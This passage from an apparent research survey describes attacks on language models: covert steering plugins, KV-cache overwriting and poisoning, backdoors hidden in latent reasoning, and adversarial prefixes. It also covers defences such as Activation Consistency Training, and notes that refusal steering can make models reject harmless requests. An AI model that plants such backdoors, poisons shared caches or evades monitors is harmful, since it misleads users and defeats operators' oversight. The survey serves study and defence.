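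### Steering plugins with a hidden second function

In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different group from both earlier Yan and colleagues) built a plugin that strengthens a model's refusals, as advertised. It also makes the model recommend a particular brand when someone asks a neutral shopping question. Testing the plugin with harmful requests would not have exposed the brand promotion.

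The plugin contains two steering vectors and a small controller. At each step, the controller computes a number from the model's current activation. If the number is above a threshold, the plugin adds the vector that promotes the brand; otherwise, it adds the vector that strengthens refusal. The researchers also tested four combinations of a refusal method and a brand-promotion method without this switch, and the methods interfered with each other. On the model and brand used for the comparison, these combinations refused 56–68% of harmful requests, whereas the plugin refused all of them.

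The table shows results for five chat models. The brand figures are averages of the published results for Coca-Cola, Pepsi, Nike, Adidas, Tesla and Mercedes.

| Model | Answers that mention the brand, without → with plugin | Harmful requests refused, without → with plugin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% → 81% | 74% → 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% → 94% | 84% → 98% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 31% → 81% | 16% → 100% |
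| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% → 75% | 96% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 77% | 92% → 96% |

Yan and colleagues define the attack's success rate as the share of answers that mention the brand. This includes mentions the model would have made anyway, and unmodified models often name Nike or Coca-Cola. The plugin increased the share by amounts ranging from 18 percentage points for Adidas in Qwen2.5-14B to 87 points for Mercedes in Llama-3.1-8B. A user would have to ask many neutral shopping questions with and without the plugin to notice the difference.

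Users might first notice the model refusing harmless requests. Under the researchers' formula, the plugin adds the refusal vector whenever it isn't promoting the brand, even when a user only wants help with a letter, and strengthening refusal often makes a model turn down harmless requests too. The study measured refusals only on safety-related questions, so it doesn't show whether the model would refuse ordinary requests often enough for users to remove the plugin.

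The researchers also audited eight open-source libraries and formats for steering models. None checked digital signatures or file hashes, and all let a plugin read and change the residual stream at any layer. Four could run code from a plugin file while loading it. This is more serious than anything the plugin does to activations, because an attacker who can run code on the user's computer may not need to steer the model. The controller also needs code to work, so a format that stores only a vector's numbers could carry a corrupted vector of the kind that Aidakhmetov and colleagues made, but presumably not the controller.

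Neither study of shared components included a reasoning model. A CoT would give the plugin's user more text in which to spot a strange preference for one brand. But when Esakkiraja and colleagues steered reasoning models towards a tool call, the models usually invented support for it, so a model steered towards a brand might also invent support for that brand.

### Overwriting a conversation's cache

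Aidakhmetov and colleagues applied their vectors only while the model read the prompt. After the first token of the answer, the vectors could affect the output only through the keys and values already in the KV cache, and the text that followed from them. This was enough to overturn many refusals, so an attacker who could write to the cache might change a model's behaviour without editing the residual stream.

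*Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan, 2025) tests an attack that replaces part of a conversation's cache with keys and values from a conversation on a different topic. The attacker can't change the prompt or the weights but can read and write the cache, either where the server stores it or while it moves between hardware components. This requires a lot of access to the server, and someone who had it could often do other damage.

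Researchers asked four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, for a technical explanation of how to make espresso. Partway through each answer, the researchers overwrote the most recent 25%, 50% or 75% of the cached history with keys and values from an explanation of how stars form and die. They changed either every layer, the first quarter of the layers or the last quarter. The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations, all of them overwrites of every layer. If the configurations were split equally among the three layer settings, about 59% of the overwrites of every layer succeeded.

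Overwriting a quarter of the layers never redirected the topic, even when those were later layers, although the paper's introduction suggests otherwise. The remaining layers still held the original history, which may have kept the model on the original topic. The test did not include any fraction between a quarter and all of the layers, so an attacker might not need to overwrite every layer.

The successful overwrites had different effects. Some models switched to stars immediately and stayed on that topic. Others returned to coffee or alternated between the two. After the researchers replaced a quarter of one 8B model's history, it kept discussing coffee for about 800 tokens, then switched to stars. With half replaced, the same model repeated "1000" until it ran out of space. With three-quarters replaced, it switched immediately but still ended with a summary table about espresso. Ganesh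 and colleagues take this as evidence that the model plans some of its answer's structure early and stores the plan in the part of the cache they had not replaced.

These results cover one pair of topics, and a user would easily notice an espresso guide that turned into an astronomy lesson. The researchers also turned off the models' chain of thought. In a reasoning model, most of the recent history would be the model's own reasoning, so an overwrite could replace that reasoning instead of the answer. The researchers suggest testing this but have not done so.

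### Contaminating a shared cache with ordinary queries

Earlier cache attacks, including history swapping and a bit-flipping attack called *CacheTrap*, required direct access to the cache. In *HIJACKKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed how an ordinary user without write access could send queries that make the server itself store the wrong keys and values. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who probed intermediate answers.)

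The vulnerability comes from a way of saving computation when many users include the same document in their prompts, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions. With prefix reuse, a server reuses the document's stored keys and values only when everything before the document is also identical. This is safe from the attack because the stored keys and values are exactly what the model would have computed. Some newer systems reuse them whenever the same passage appears, regardless of what comes before it. Zhang and colleagues cite LMCache as a commercial platform that does this.

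The stored keys and values aren't determined by the passage alone. At layer $l$ and position $i$, they are

$$k_i^{(l)} = W_K\, x_i^{(l)}, \qquad v_i^{(l)} = W_V\, x_i^{(l)}$$

and above the first layer, the residual stream $x_i^{(l)}$ already contains information that attention heads have copied from earlier positions. A passage that follows one opening therefore has different keys and values from the same passage after another opening. In the researchers' measurements, a change of opening altered the keys by about 50% and the values by about 25%, whereas a change of 20% was enough to affect the model's output.

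The attacker puts an optimised opening in front of a document that other people are likely to use, and sends both to the service. The opening alters the keys and values that the server computes for the document and stores. When another user later sends the same document with a question, the server reuses the stored keys and values, and the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. The second user's prompt contains nothing unusual, so no filter that reads the prompt could catch the attack.

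The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 200 questions from each of four datasets. When the system reused keys and values without correction, the models gave the chosen wrong answer 90–100% of the time. Such systems usually recompute some of the reused values to preserve accuracy. With a tenth recomputed, the rate was still 75–100%. Placing about 2,000 tokens of unrelated text between the document and the question reduced the rate to just under 50%.

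To check whether the opening had to be optimised, they tried simpler ones on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Text placed before the document | Chosen wrong answer given |
| --- | --- |
| Optimised opening | 100% |
| False information in plain language | 23.5% |
| Plain instruction to give the wrong answer | 17.5% |
| Random tokens | 0% |

The results for plain language are worrying because someone with no access to any model's gradients could sometimes succeed. They also suggest that ordinary users might occasionally contaminate one another's answers by accident, though the researchers did not test this.

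All these rates assume that the victim's prompt hits the contaminated cache entry. The attacker also has to guess what the victim will ask, because each opening targets one question and one wrong answer. The exact wording hardly matters, since the attack still succeeded 94% of the time with paraphrased questions.

The attack was much weaker when prepared on a different model from the target. Openings optimised on Llama-3.1-8B produced the attacker's chosen answer about 37% of the time in Llama-3.3-70B and about 11% in Qwen3-4B. They changed the answer far more often, about 75% and 88% of the time respectively, but this is a poor measure of control. Reusing keys and values from the wrong context can harm a model even without an attack, and on one dataset it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 73% to 58%.

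Qwen3-8B can work as a reasoning model, but the researchers told all the models to give concise answers based on the document. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a long chain of thought would spread the error or let the model correct it by rereading the document. Rereading might not help much, because the attention heads would retrieve the same contaminated keys and values.

### Discarded reasoning in a reused cache

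Some experimental systems keep the keys and values from a model's earlier answers, so that the model can build on them when it gets a similar question. To save space, such a system may discard the reasoning that led to an answer. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, found that the discarded reasoning can still affect later users. Their attack has four steps:

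1. Through ordinary chat, the attacker gets the model to write misleading reasoning that supports a wrong answer.
2. The model then writes a normal-looking response containing the wrong answer. The keys and values of this response depend partly on the reasoning before it.
3. The system discards the reasoning, checks the text of the response, and stores its keys and values.
4. Another user asks a similar question. The system retrieves the stored keys and values, and the model continues from them.

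The researchers tested three chat models on science questions from GPQA and on two sets of programming tasks, MBPP and BigCodeBench. An attack on a programming task counted as successful if the code ran and behaved as the attacker had chosen. The table gives success rates for GPQA, MBPP and BigCodeBench, in that order.

| Model | Later user asks the same question | Later user asks a related question |
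| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% / 57% / 61% | 24% / 44% / 28% |
| GLM-4-9B | 79% / 71% / 77% | 22% / 46% / 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% / 40% / 67% | 20% / 37% / 22% |

The GPQA results for related questions may show no effect. Each question has four options, and the attacker's target is one of the wrong ones, so a model that guessed would pick it 25% of the time. The researchers note that models sometimes chose the target even without a contaminated cache, but they don't report how often this happened on the related questions. The programming results are more convincing because a model is less likely to produce the attacker's chosen behaviour by chance.

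Both the discarded reasoning and the wrong answer in the stored response can influence the model. To separate their effects, Zhu and colleagues (a different group from the one that amplified reflection) recomputed the keys and values of the same response without the reasoning in front of it. Attacks succeeded more often with the original keys and values for every model and dataset, especially on programming tasks. This shows that the reasoning had an effect that the response text alone did not preserve.

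The text was still essential. The attack succeeded in only 0–29% of cases when the researchers used misleading reasoning but did not control the response that followed. Yang and colleagues' refusal experiments could not show how much leftover keys and values add to the text's effect, because their model recomputed them. Zhu and colleagues' comparison isolates this contribution, but for wrong answers in chat models rather than refusal in a reasoning model.

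The researchers describe the attack as requiring only chat access, but they did not test the whole process. For the success rates above, they built the caches directly from prepared reasoning and responses. In a separate test on 30 questions, they searched for prompts that would make a model write suitable reasoning and responses itself, and succeeded in 94% of trials within 20 attempts. An attacker would have to succeed at both steps and also get the result stored and retrieved.

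The system's text check, a detector for prompt injection (hidden instructions in a model's input), flagged only 1% of the stored responses. The responses contained wrong answers rather than hidden instructions, and detectors of this kind don't check whether an answer is correct. The discarded reasoning contained more that a check could have detected.

None of the three models that Zhu and colleagues tested was a reasoning model. Reasoning models would be an obvious target for this attack, because they write long chains of thought that a system might well discard once it has the answer. But they might recover more often, since they would reason about the new question before answering it.

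### Demonstrations and real incidents

All of these attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and none of the studies reports an attack on a real service or its users. People do share steering vectors, and companies do use caches that ignore the surrounding context. But the audit of steering libraries found missing safeguards rather than malicious plugins, and Zhang and colleagues attacked their own simulation of a shared cache.

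A lack of known incidents would be only weak evidence that nobody has tried these attacks. A corrupted vector leaves the model's weights unchanged and still has its advertised effect. A contaminated cache entry affects someone whose prompt looks normal, and it may be gone by the time anyone investigates. The victim would see a wrong answer or an odd recommendation, which language models also produce without an attacker. An operator would probably need a copy of the stored keys and values to compare with freshly computed ones, or a record of which vectors the model was using at the time, to confirm an attack.

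## Attacks on models that reason without words

People can read a reasoning model's CoT, although it may be a poor guide to the model's answer. A latent reasoning model carries out its intermediate steps in activation vectors instead of text, so people can't read them directly. Researchers build these models mainly to save computation, since a few vectors can replace a long CoT. They have tested the models' security by planting backdoors during training and by making small changes to the input.

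### How COCONUT reasons

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced COCONUT (Chain of Continuous Thought) and tested it on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. An ordinary model's next input is the vector $e(w)$ of the word $w$ it has just picked. COCONUT skips the word and feeds the final activation $h_t$ straight back:

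$$\text{ordinary: } \text{input}_{t+1} = e(w) \qquad\qquad \text{latent: } \text{input}_{t+1} = h_t$$

After a fixed number of latent steps, the model goes back to words and writes its answer. Training starts with written solutions. At each stage, one or two latent steps replace another written step, beginning with the first. The training rewards only correct prediction of the remaining text, so the latent steps need not express what the written steps said.

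On GSM8K, COCONUT scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for GPT-2 trained to write a CoT and 16.5% for GPT-2 trained to answer directly. On ProsQA, a logic puzzle about finding a path through made-up categories, COCONUT scored 97.0% and the GPT-2 trained to write a CoT scored 77.5%.

In an ordinary model, a small change to the final activation affects later steps only if it changes the chosen word. A latent model feeds the whole vector back in as its next input, including anything an attacker has added, and does not write out this reasoning for a reader to check.

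Researchers can still convert a latent vector into word probabilities. When Hao and colleagues did this, they found several candidate next steps at once and concluded that COCONUT searches them in parallel. However, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a control model that had fixed, learned tokens in place of the fed-back vectors. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained to read two models built with CODI, a method that trains latent steps to match the activations of a model that writes its CoT. The network picked the model's final answer from four candidates 72–76% of the time. This is useful for monitoring, but it identifies a likely answer without showing the reasons for it.

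### A backdoor planted in training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger in the input. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026), the attacker trains a latent reasoning model and publishes it for others to download. The training jointly adjusts the input vector of one trigger token and all of the model's weights. The model then gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker when a question contains the trigger, and answers other questions as usual.

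Parekh tested COCONUT and SimCoT. SimCoT is a version of CODI with extra supervision for each step, and the one tested was built on Llama 3.2. The success rate is the share of questions for which the model gives the correct answer without the trigger but the attacker's answer with it.

| Model | Task | Accuracy without trigger, before → after attack | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCONUT, 124M | ProntoQA (true-or-false logic) | 100.0% → 99.5% | 100% |
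| COCONUT, 124M | ProsQA | 99.5% → 98.5% | 100% |
| SimCoT, 1B | GSM8K | 34.0% → 34.0% | 100% |
| SimCoT, 3B | GSM8K | 50.0% → 50.5% | 99.7% |

The SimCoT backdoors also worked on three arithmetic datasets that the attacker had not trained on, with success rates of 94.4–100%. Accuracy hardly changed in any of these tests, though the larger models already had low accuracy before the attack. A similar attack on a 1B CODI model lowered its accuracy from 46% to 33.5%, a drop that an operator might notice.

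Parekh then fine-tuned the backdoored COCONUT model on 9,000 clean examples for 25 epochs (complete passes through the data). At the two lower learning rates, the attack still succeeded 99–100% of the time. At the highest rate, it succeeded 0–69% of the time, depending on another training setting, while accuracy stayed at 99% or above. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate can therefore remove this backdoor, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger could not check whether the backdoor was gone.

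Parekh explains the attack as a small change at the input that grows as the model feeds its activations back through itself. The evidence for growth is mixed. In a weaker version of the attack, which succeeded 63% of the time, the trigger's effect on the activations pointed more towards the wrong answer at later steps, with cosine similarity rising from 0.18 to 0.93. In the full-strength version, the similarity was already 0.79 at the first step and ended at 0.72. In the 3B model, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.79. Cosine similarity measures only direction, so even the rise in the weaker version doesn't show that the effect grew in size.

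Parekh's results show that the backdoor can work when there is no written reasoning to reveal it. Parekh did not plant the same backdoor in a model without latent steps, so the results do not show that feeding activations back makes a backdoor more effective. Since the attacker retrains all the weights, the layers may produce most of the effect in a single pass.

### Correct answers in the latent vectors

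Parekh converted the latent vectors into word probabilities on ProsQA. With the trigger present, each vector still favoured the correct answer, even though the model's output was always wrong. Parekh concludes that the backdoor is in the relationships between the vectors, not in any single vector. A monitor that decoded an answer from one vector at a time would therefore miss it. The monitor would have to examine the vectors together or look at the position where the model writes its answer. In COCONUT, triggered and clean runs diverged at that position only in the upper third of the layers.

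A linear probe trained on labelled examples perfectly separated triggered runs from clean ones (AUROC of 1) using only the first latent vector. That vector therefore contains evidence of the trigger even when it decodes to the right answer. But training the probe requires examples of the trigger, which a defender would not normally have.

A simpler explanation for the correct answers is that COCONUT may barely use its latent vectors on ProsQA. When Aswal and colleagues removed every latent step from their own GPT-2 COCONUT model, its accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K. If Parekh's model also barely uses these vectors on ProsQA, the trigger could affect the answer directly through the attention heads. The vectors would still encode the correct answer because the backdoor could work without changing them.

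This explanation fits one of Parekh's results on ProntoQA, where adding random noise to the latent vectors as a defence changed neither the attack's success nor the model's ordinary accuracy. Parekh says the attack resists noise because the triggered activations cluster tightly, but both results would also be explained if the model did not use the vectors. A direct test would leave the trigger in the prompt and replace the latent vectors with those from a run without the trigger. If the answer stayed wrong, the backdoor would not depend on the latent vectors.

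In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) planted a backdoor with two triggers in GPT-2 COCONUT, using short stories about moral choices. The training data paired the first trigger with harmful reasoning and a harmless answer, and both triggers with harmful reasoning and a harmful answer. The trained model gave harmless answers 94.2% of the time with no trigger, 91.7% with the first alone and 12.4% with both. A probe distinguished runs with the first trigger from clean runs with an AUROC of 0.95 at the first latent step, but only 0.65 at the sixth.

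Ramjee suggests that the model plans something harmful early on and then suppresses it. But the first trigger separates the two groups in both the probe's training and test data, so the probe may be detecting traces of that token, which could fade over later steps. A model that only checked for both triggers before answering would also behave this way, without any harmful reasoning. Whichever explanation is right, a monitor that read only the last latent vector would miss most of the signal.

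### Small changes to questions and images

An attacker who cannot control training may still be able to change the input. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested five text models on school mathematics and three image models on visual questions. For text, they used gradients to find a meaningless prefix of three or five tokens that pushed the model towards a wrong answer. They also tried random tokens and 30 irrelevant facts, such as the number of days in April. Neither of these attacks needs access to the model's internals.

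The table shows results for 300 GSM8K questions. The last column is the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct, averaged over the irrelevant facts.

| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy, original question | Accuracy, five-token prefix | Correct answers kept, irrelevant fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Written | 40.7% | 25.3% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Written | 77.3% | 61.4% | 86% |
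| CODI | Latent | 56.0% | 3.9% | 64% |
| SIM-CoT | Latent | 42.7% | 0.9% | 40% |
| PCCoT | Latent | 48.3% | 1.1% | 44% |
| CoLaR | Latent | 27.3% | 0.2% | 32% |
| RoT | Latent | 24.3% | 4.2% | 47% |

CODI and CoLaR are most fairly compared with the models they were built from, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model respectively. Both lost far more accuracy to the optimised prefix than those models did, probably in part because latent steps are easier to attack with gradients. Unlike a choice of word, a latent step lets gradients through, so the search can trace a prefix's effect all the way to the answer. Researchers rely on the same property to train COCONUT's latent steps.

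The attack that adds irrelevant facts doesn't depend on gradients, and the gap was smaller for it, especially for CODI. Training may explain some of the remaining gap. CODI had extra training on GSM8K-style problems, and Wang and colleagues found that a CODI model solved 82% of problems from its training data but 42% of new ones. An extra sentence could easily confuse a model that has fitted one kind of problem so closely, whether or not it reasons in words. To separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning without words, researchers would have to train the same Llama model on the same problems with written solutions.

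Numbers were especially disruptive. About 70% of the optimised five-token prefixes for CODI contained a number, compared with 1% for Llama. CODI's accuracy fell to 8% when Chen and colleagues allowed any token in the prefix, but only to 26% when they excluded tokens with numbers.

The image attacks changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, which is hard to see. On V\*, a test of finding small details, the latent models' accuracy fell from 70–73% to 0.3–6.3%. Accuracy fell from 42% to 8.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model all three were built from, which writes out its reasoning. Under random pixel noise, the latent models kept slightly more of their correct answers on average than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did.

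### Whether the latent steps affect the answer

Chen and colleagues also ran a replacement test, which the backdoor study lacked. They kept the question fixed and swapped the reasoning between the original and attacked versions. For comparison, they did the same with the written CoT of Qwen3-0.6B.

| Model | Original question, own → attacked reasoning | Attacked question, own → original reasoning |
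| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B (written) | 70.7% → 35.3% | 32.3% → 70.3% |
| CODI | 56.0% → 33.0% | 2.7% → 25.7% |
| SIM-CoT | 42.7% → 10.7% | 0.7% → 23.7% |
| PCCoT | 48.3% → 25.0% | 0.3% → 30.3% |
| CoLaR | 27.3% → 1.0% | 0.0% → 25.3% |
| RoT | 24.3% → 23.7% | 0.7% → 1.0% |

In CoLaR, as in the model that reasons in writing, nearly all of the attack's effect passed through the reasoning, while in RoT almost none did. The other three models were in between, with the prefix affecting their answers both through the latent steps and directly.

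The image models resembled RoT more closely. On V\*, replacing all the latent vectors with zeros left LVR at 72% and SkiLa at 73%, though Monet fell from 70% to 62%. The attack targeted the model's preferred answer just before latent reasoning began, and the latent steps seldom corrected it. These steps also hardly changed under attack, so a monitor comparing them with normal ones would have had little to detect.

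Latent steps can have little effect on the output of larger text models too. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied COCONUT training to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then changed their activations during reasoning to make them comply with harmful requests. Changing the latent steps worked for 0–10% of requests, and changing a written CoT worked for 12–58%. Swapping latent steps between unrelated MMLU questions lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points, whereas swapping written CoTs lowered it by 19 to 50 points.

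These models would be hard to attack through their latent steps, but only because the steps did so little. The models had learned latent reasoning on ProntoQA, which GPT-2 can solve almost perfectly without latent reasoning, and were tested on quite different tasks. The results may reflect that training more than what an 8-billion-parameter model could do with latent steps.

### From research models to larger systems

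Parekh writes that no commercial system uses these architectures. Most of the research models are small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, studies versions of GPT-2, a 1B Llama model and a 4B Qwen model. Small models are enough to show that a latent reasoning model can carry a backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Someone who controlled the training of a larger model could try the same attack, but success at 1B and 3B does not predict how often it would work in a model hundreds of times larger.

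GPT-2 needed its latent steps for arithmetic, while the 7–8B models ignored theirs on MMLU, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses them. None of these studies tested a larger model trained to solve long problems entirely in latent steps. Such a model would have to depend on those steps, so an attacker would have more to gain by changing them and a monitor could learn more from reading them.

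## Tests of defences

Developers can defend a model while they train it, while it runs, or in the system that serves it to users. None of these defences does much to stop someone who has the weights. They can leave out a run-time defence, because it is extra software. Training changes the weights, but more training can change them again. Ablating a single direction also suppressed most refusals in the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested. Labunets (2026) points out in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that closed models face this threat too, because insiders and thieves can obtain their weights.

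Defences are more useful against attackers who can only send prompts, publish a steering vector or fill a shared cache, because the operator still controls everything else. Even against these attackers, a good result on a fixed list of attacks may be weak evidence that a defence works, because a real attacker can learn about the defence by trial and error and adapt the attack.

### Activation Consistency Training

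Many jailbreaks work by disguise. A model that refuses a harmful question may answer it when it comes as part of a teacher's lesson plan. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) aims to give the disguised request the same activations as the plain one. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied it to five reasoning models:

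1. They paired about 100 harmful requests with disguised versions, chosen or written to get past the original model.
2. The original model read each plain request, and they recorded its activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, usually about six. These tokens are fixed text that closes the user's message and opens the response, so they are the same in both versions.
3. A copy of the model read the disguised version, and they measured how far its activations at those tokens were from the recorded ones.
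4. They adjusted a small set of add-on weights in the copy to reduce this distance.
5. They did the same with harmless prompts, comparing each prompt with itself, so that the copy's activations on ordinary requests would stay the same.

The quantity they reduced in step 4 is

$$L = \sum_{l}\sum_{t} \left\lVert h_{\text{copy}}^{(l,t)}(\text{disguised}) - h_{\text{original}}^{(l,t)}(\text{plain}) \right\rVert^2$$

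where $l$ runs over the layers and $t$ over the shared tokens. The training never specifies what the model should write. If it works, the model is in nearly the same state just before its CoT whether or not the request is disguised, and refuses the disguised version because it would have refused the plain one. In principle, ACT should therefore do little for harmful requests that the model already answers when someone asks plainly.

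Shah and colleagues compared ACT with Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which trains the copy to reproduce the original's whole CoT and answer to the plain request. They tested both with one fixed jailbreak for each of 98 new requests, then with an adaptive attacker. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter language model that they trained separately against each defended model by reinforcement learning. It received the target's replies and their StrongREJECT scores, and had 40 attempts at each request. The attack succeeded if any attempt scored at least 0.5. Each cell below gives the percentages for no defence, BCT and ACT, in that order.

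| Model | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 51.0 / 2.4 | 100 / 36 / 14 | 60.9 / 58.8 / 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 18.4 / 0.0 | 100 / 30 / 0 | 80.3 / 79.3 / 75.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 14.3 / 11.2 | 88 / 57 / 33 | 69.6 / 69.2 / 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 0.0 / 1.0 | 97 / 15 / 0 | 75.9 / 73.5 / 70.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 0.0 / 4.5 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 80.7 / 75.2 |

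ACT did at least as well as BCT against the adaptive attacker in every model, and reduced the attacker's success rate to 1% or less in three of them. But the adaptive rates are not upper limits on what an attacker could achieve. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 36% of requests despite having 40 attempts, while the fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 51% with a single attempt each. Someone who tried both would have succeeded on at least 51%.

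The attacker also saw only text. Shah and colleagues did not test attacks that use the model's gradients, such as Yamaguchi and colleagues' search for prompts that lower caution in the activations. Such attacks would be a harder test, because ACT works on activations at a known position, and an attacker with a copy of the model could search for a prompt that changes those activations.

ACT reduces accuracy more than BCT does. With ACT, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on MMLU fell by 7.9 points, which means it made about 50% more mistakes. MMLU doesn't measure false refusals, and Shah and colleagues did not report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

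They also trained the five models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the input. On one benchmark, ACT reduced the success rate of fixed injections against Qwen3-8B from 65% to 0.7%, but an adaptive attacker with eight attempts per example still succeeded on 59% of examples. The adaptive attacker succeeded on nearly all examples against Gemma and on 37% to 63% against the remaining models. Tests without an adaptive attacker can therefore be misleading.

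### When the chain of thought already agrees

Yang and colleagues overturned about half of one model's refusals by giving it CoTs written under steering. In a similar test, Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's CoT with one in which the undefended model had agreed to the disguised request, then let the defended model write the answer. With ACT, all five models refused at least 98% of the time, whereas with BCT most of them often complied.

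Two stronger versions were tested on Qwen3-8B with ACT. The first left the compliant CoT unfinished. The model continued the compliant reasoning for an average of 342 tokens before changing course, and refused 95% of the time. The second also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer, and the model refused all 82 requests.

BCT probably fails here because it trains the model to write a safe CoT and then refuse, and the replacement CoT removes the safe one. Shah and colleagues suggest that ACT encodes the refusal before the CoT begins. The 342 tokens of further compliant reasoning fit that explanation less well. The add-on weights are active at every token, not only at the six where the training measured the distance, so the model may also work out the refusal again later in the CoT or when it starts its answer.

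### Reversing the learned direction

If ACT stores its protection along one direction, an attacker who can edit activations might cancel it. To find such a direction, Shah and colleagues ran the original and ACT models on the same jailbreaks and, at each layer, averaged the difference in their activations at the shared tokens. They then tested whether subtracting this direction made the ACT model comply and whether adding it made the original model refuse. The table gives refusal rates at the strongest usable setting they report.

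| Model | Jailbreaks, ACT model with direction subtracted | Jailbreaks, original model with direction added | Harmless prompts, original model with direction added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 100% | 21% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 99% | 56% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 5% | 72% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 98% | 34% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 53% | – |

Subtracting the direction almost completely removed the protection in both Qwen models, and the researchers confirmed that the sampled responses contained harmful content. Phi-4-reasoning gave many empty responses, so its 5% overstates how often the attack produced a useful answer. In Gemma, the protection survived at this strength, and much stronger steering broke the model. The GPT-OSS-20B responses were too degraded to judge, except when the direction was making the original model refuse.

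This attack has limited use because computing the direction requires both the protected model and the original, and someone who has the original can attack that instead. The result matters more for a developer who releases only the protected version. In two models, the protection depended on one direction per layer, and an attacker might find a similar direction by comparing the protected model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Shah and colleagues did not try this standard difference-in-means method, so it is unknown whether ACT makes a model any harder to ablate with it.

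The direction could also serve as a defence without any training. Adding it at half the strength shown in the table made the original Qwen3-8B refuse 61% of jailbreaks and none of the harmless prompts.

### More varied refusals

Ablation works well because a single direction accounts for so much of a model's refusal behaviour. Labunets attributes this partly to the training data, in which a large share of refusals begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry".

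Suppose that $w_r$ is the vector the model uses to score the word $r$ as its next output, and that training wants refusal $i$ to begin with the word $r_i$. The gradient at the last layer is

$$g_i = W p_i - w_{r_i}$$

where $W$ contains the vectors for all words and $p_i$ the model's current probabilities for them. Training moves the activation against the gradient, and therefore towards $w_{r_i}$. If every refusal begins with the same word, every example pushes in much the same direction.

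To measure how far a set of vectors spreads, Labunets uses the stable rank, which compares the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the matrix that contains them:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 when all the vectors lie along one line, and rises as they spread over more directions. For the opening words of refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word. If 80% of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25, and if refusals begin with 16 words equally often, it is 16. The refusal activations of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

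Labunets then fine-tuned this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words. To make the versions comparable, Labunets stopped each run at the first checkpoint where the model refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the refusal activations spread over more directions, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals.

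An attacker who knew about this defence would remove several directions at once. Labunets did not test that attack, and considers varied wording alone unlikely to be a complete defence. Varied wording could still hinder the attack, since removing more directions is more likely to damage the model. The experiment can't measure how many false refusals the defence would cause, because it deliberately trained the model to refuse harmless questions.

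A reasoning model might also gain less from this training. It usually opens its CoT with a word such as "Okay" whether or not it will refuse, and the varied refusal openings would come only after the CoT. The signal that makes it refuse could therefore remain concentrated in the CoT.

### Training under attack

Latent adversarial training deals with altered activations more directly, by altering them during training. Researchers developed it in 2024 and used it to make chat models harder to jailbreak. At each step, a search finds the change to the activations that makes the model behave worst, and the training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it:

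$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta,\delta}(x),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for the change to the activations, $\varepsilon$ for its maximum size, and $L$ for how far the output is from the desired response $y$.

This training rewards resistance, unlike the steering-detection training described earlier, which taught models to report altered activations but left them no harder to steer. However, its protection depends on $\varepsilon$, and an attacker who edits the activations can make larger changes than those used in training. The early experiments on chat models don't show whether the protection would last through a long CoT. A change too small to affect a short answer could still alter one sentence of the reasoning, and the model would then build on that sentence. ACT does not train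 against such changes, and Shah and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

### Adding a safety reminder to the activations

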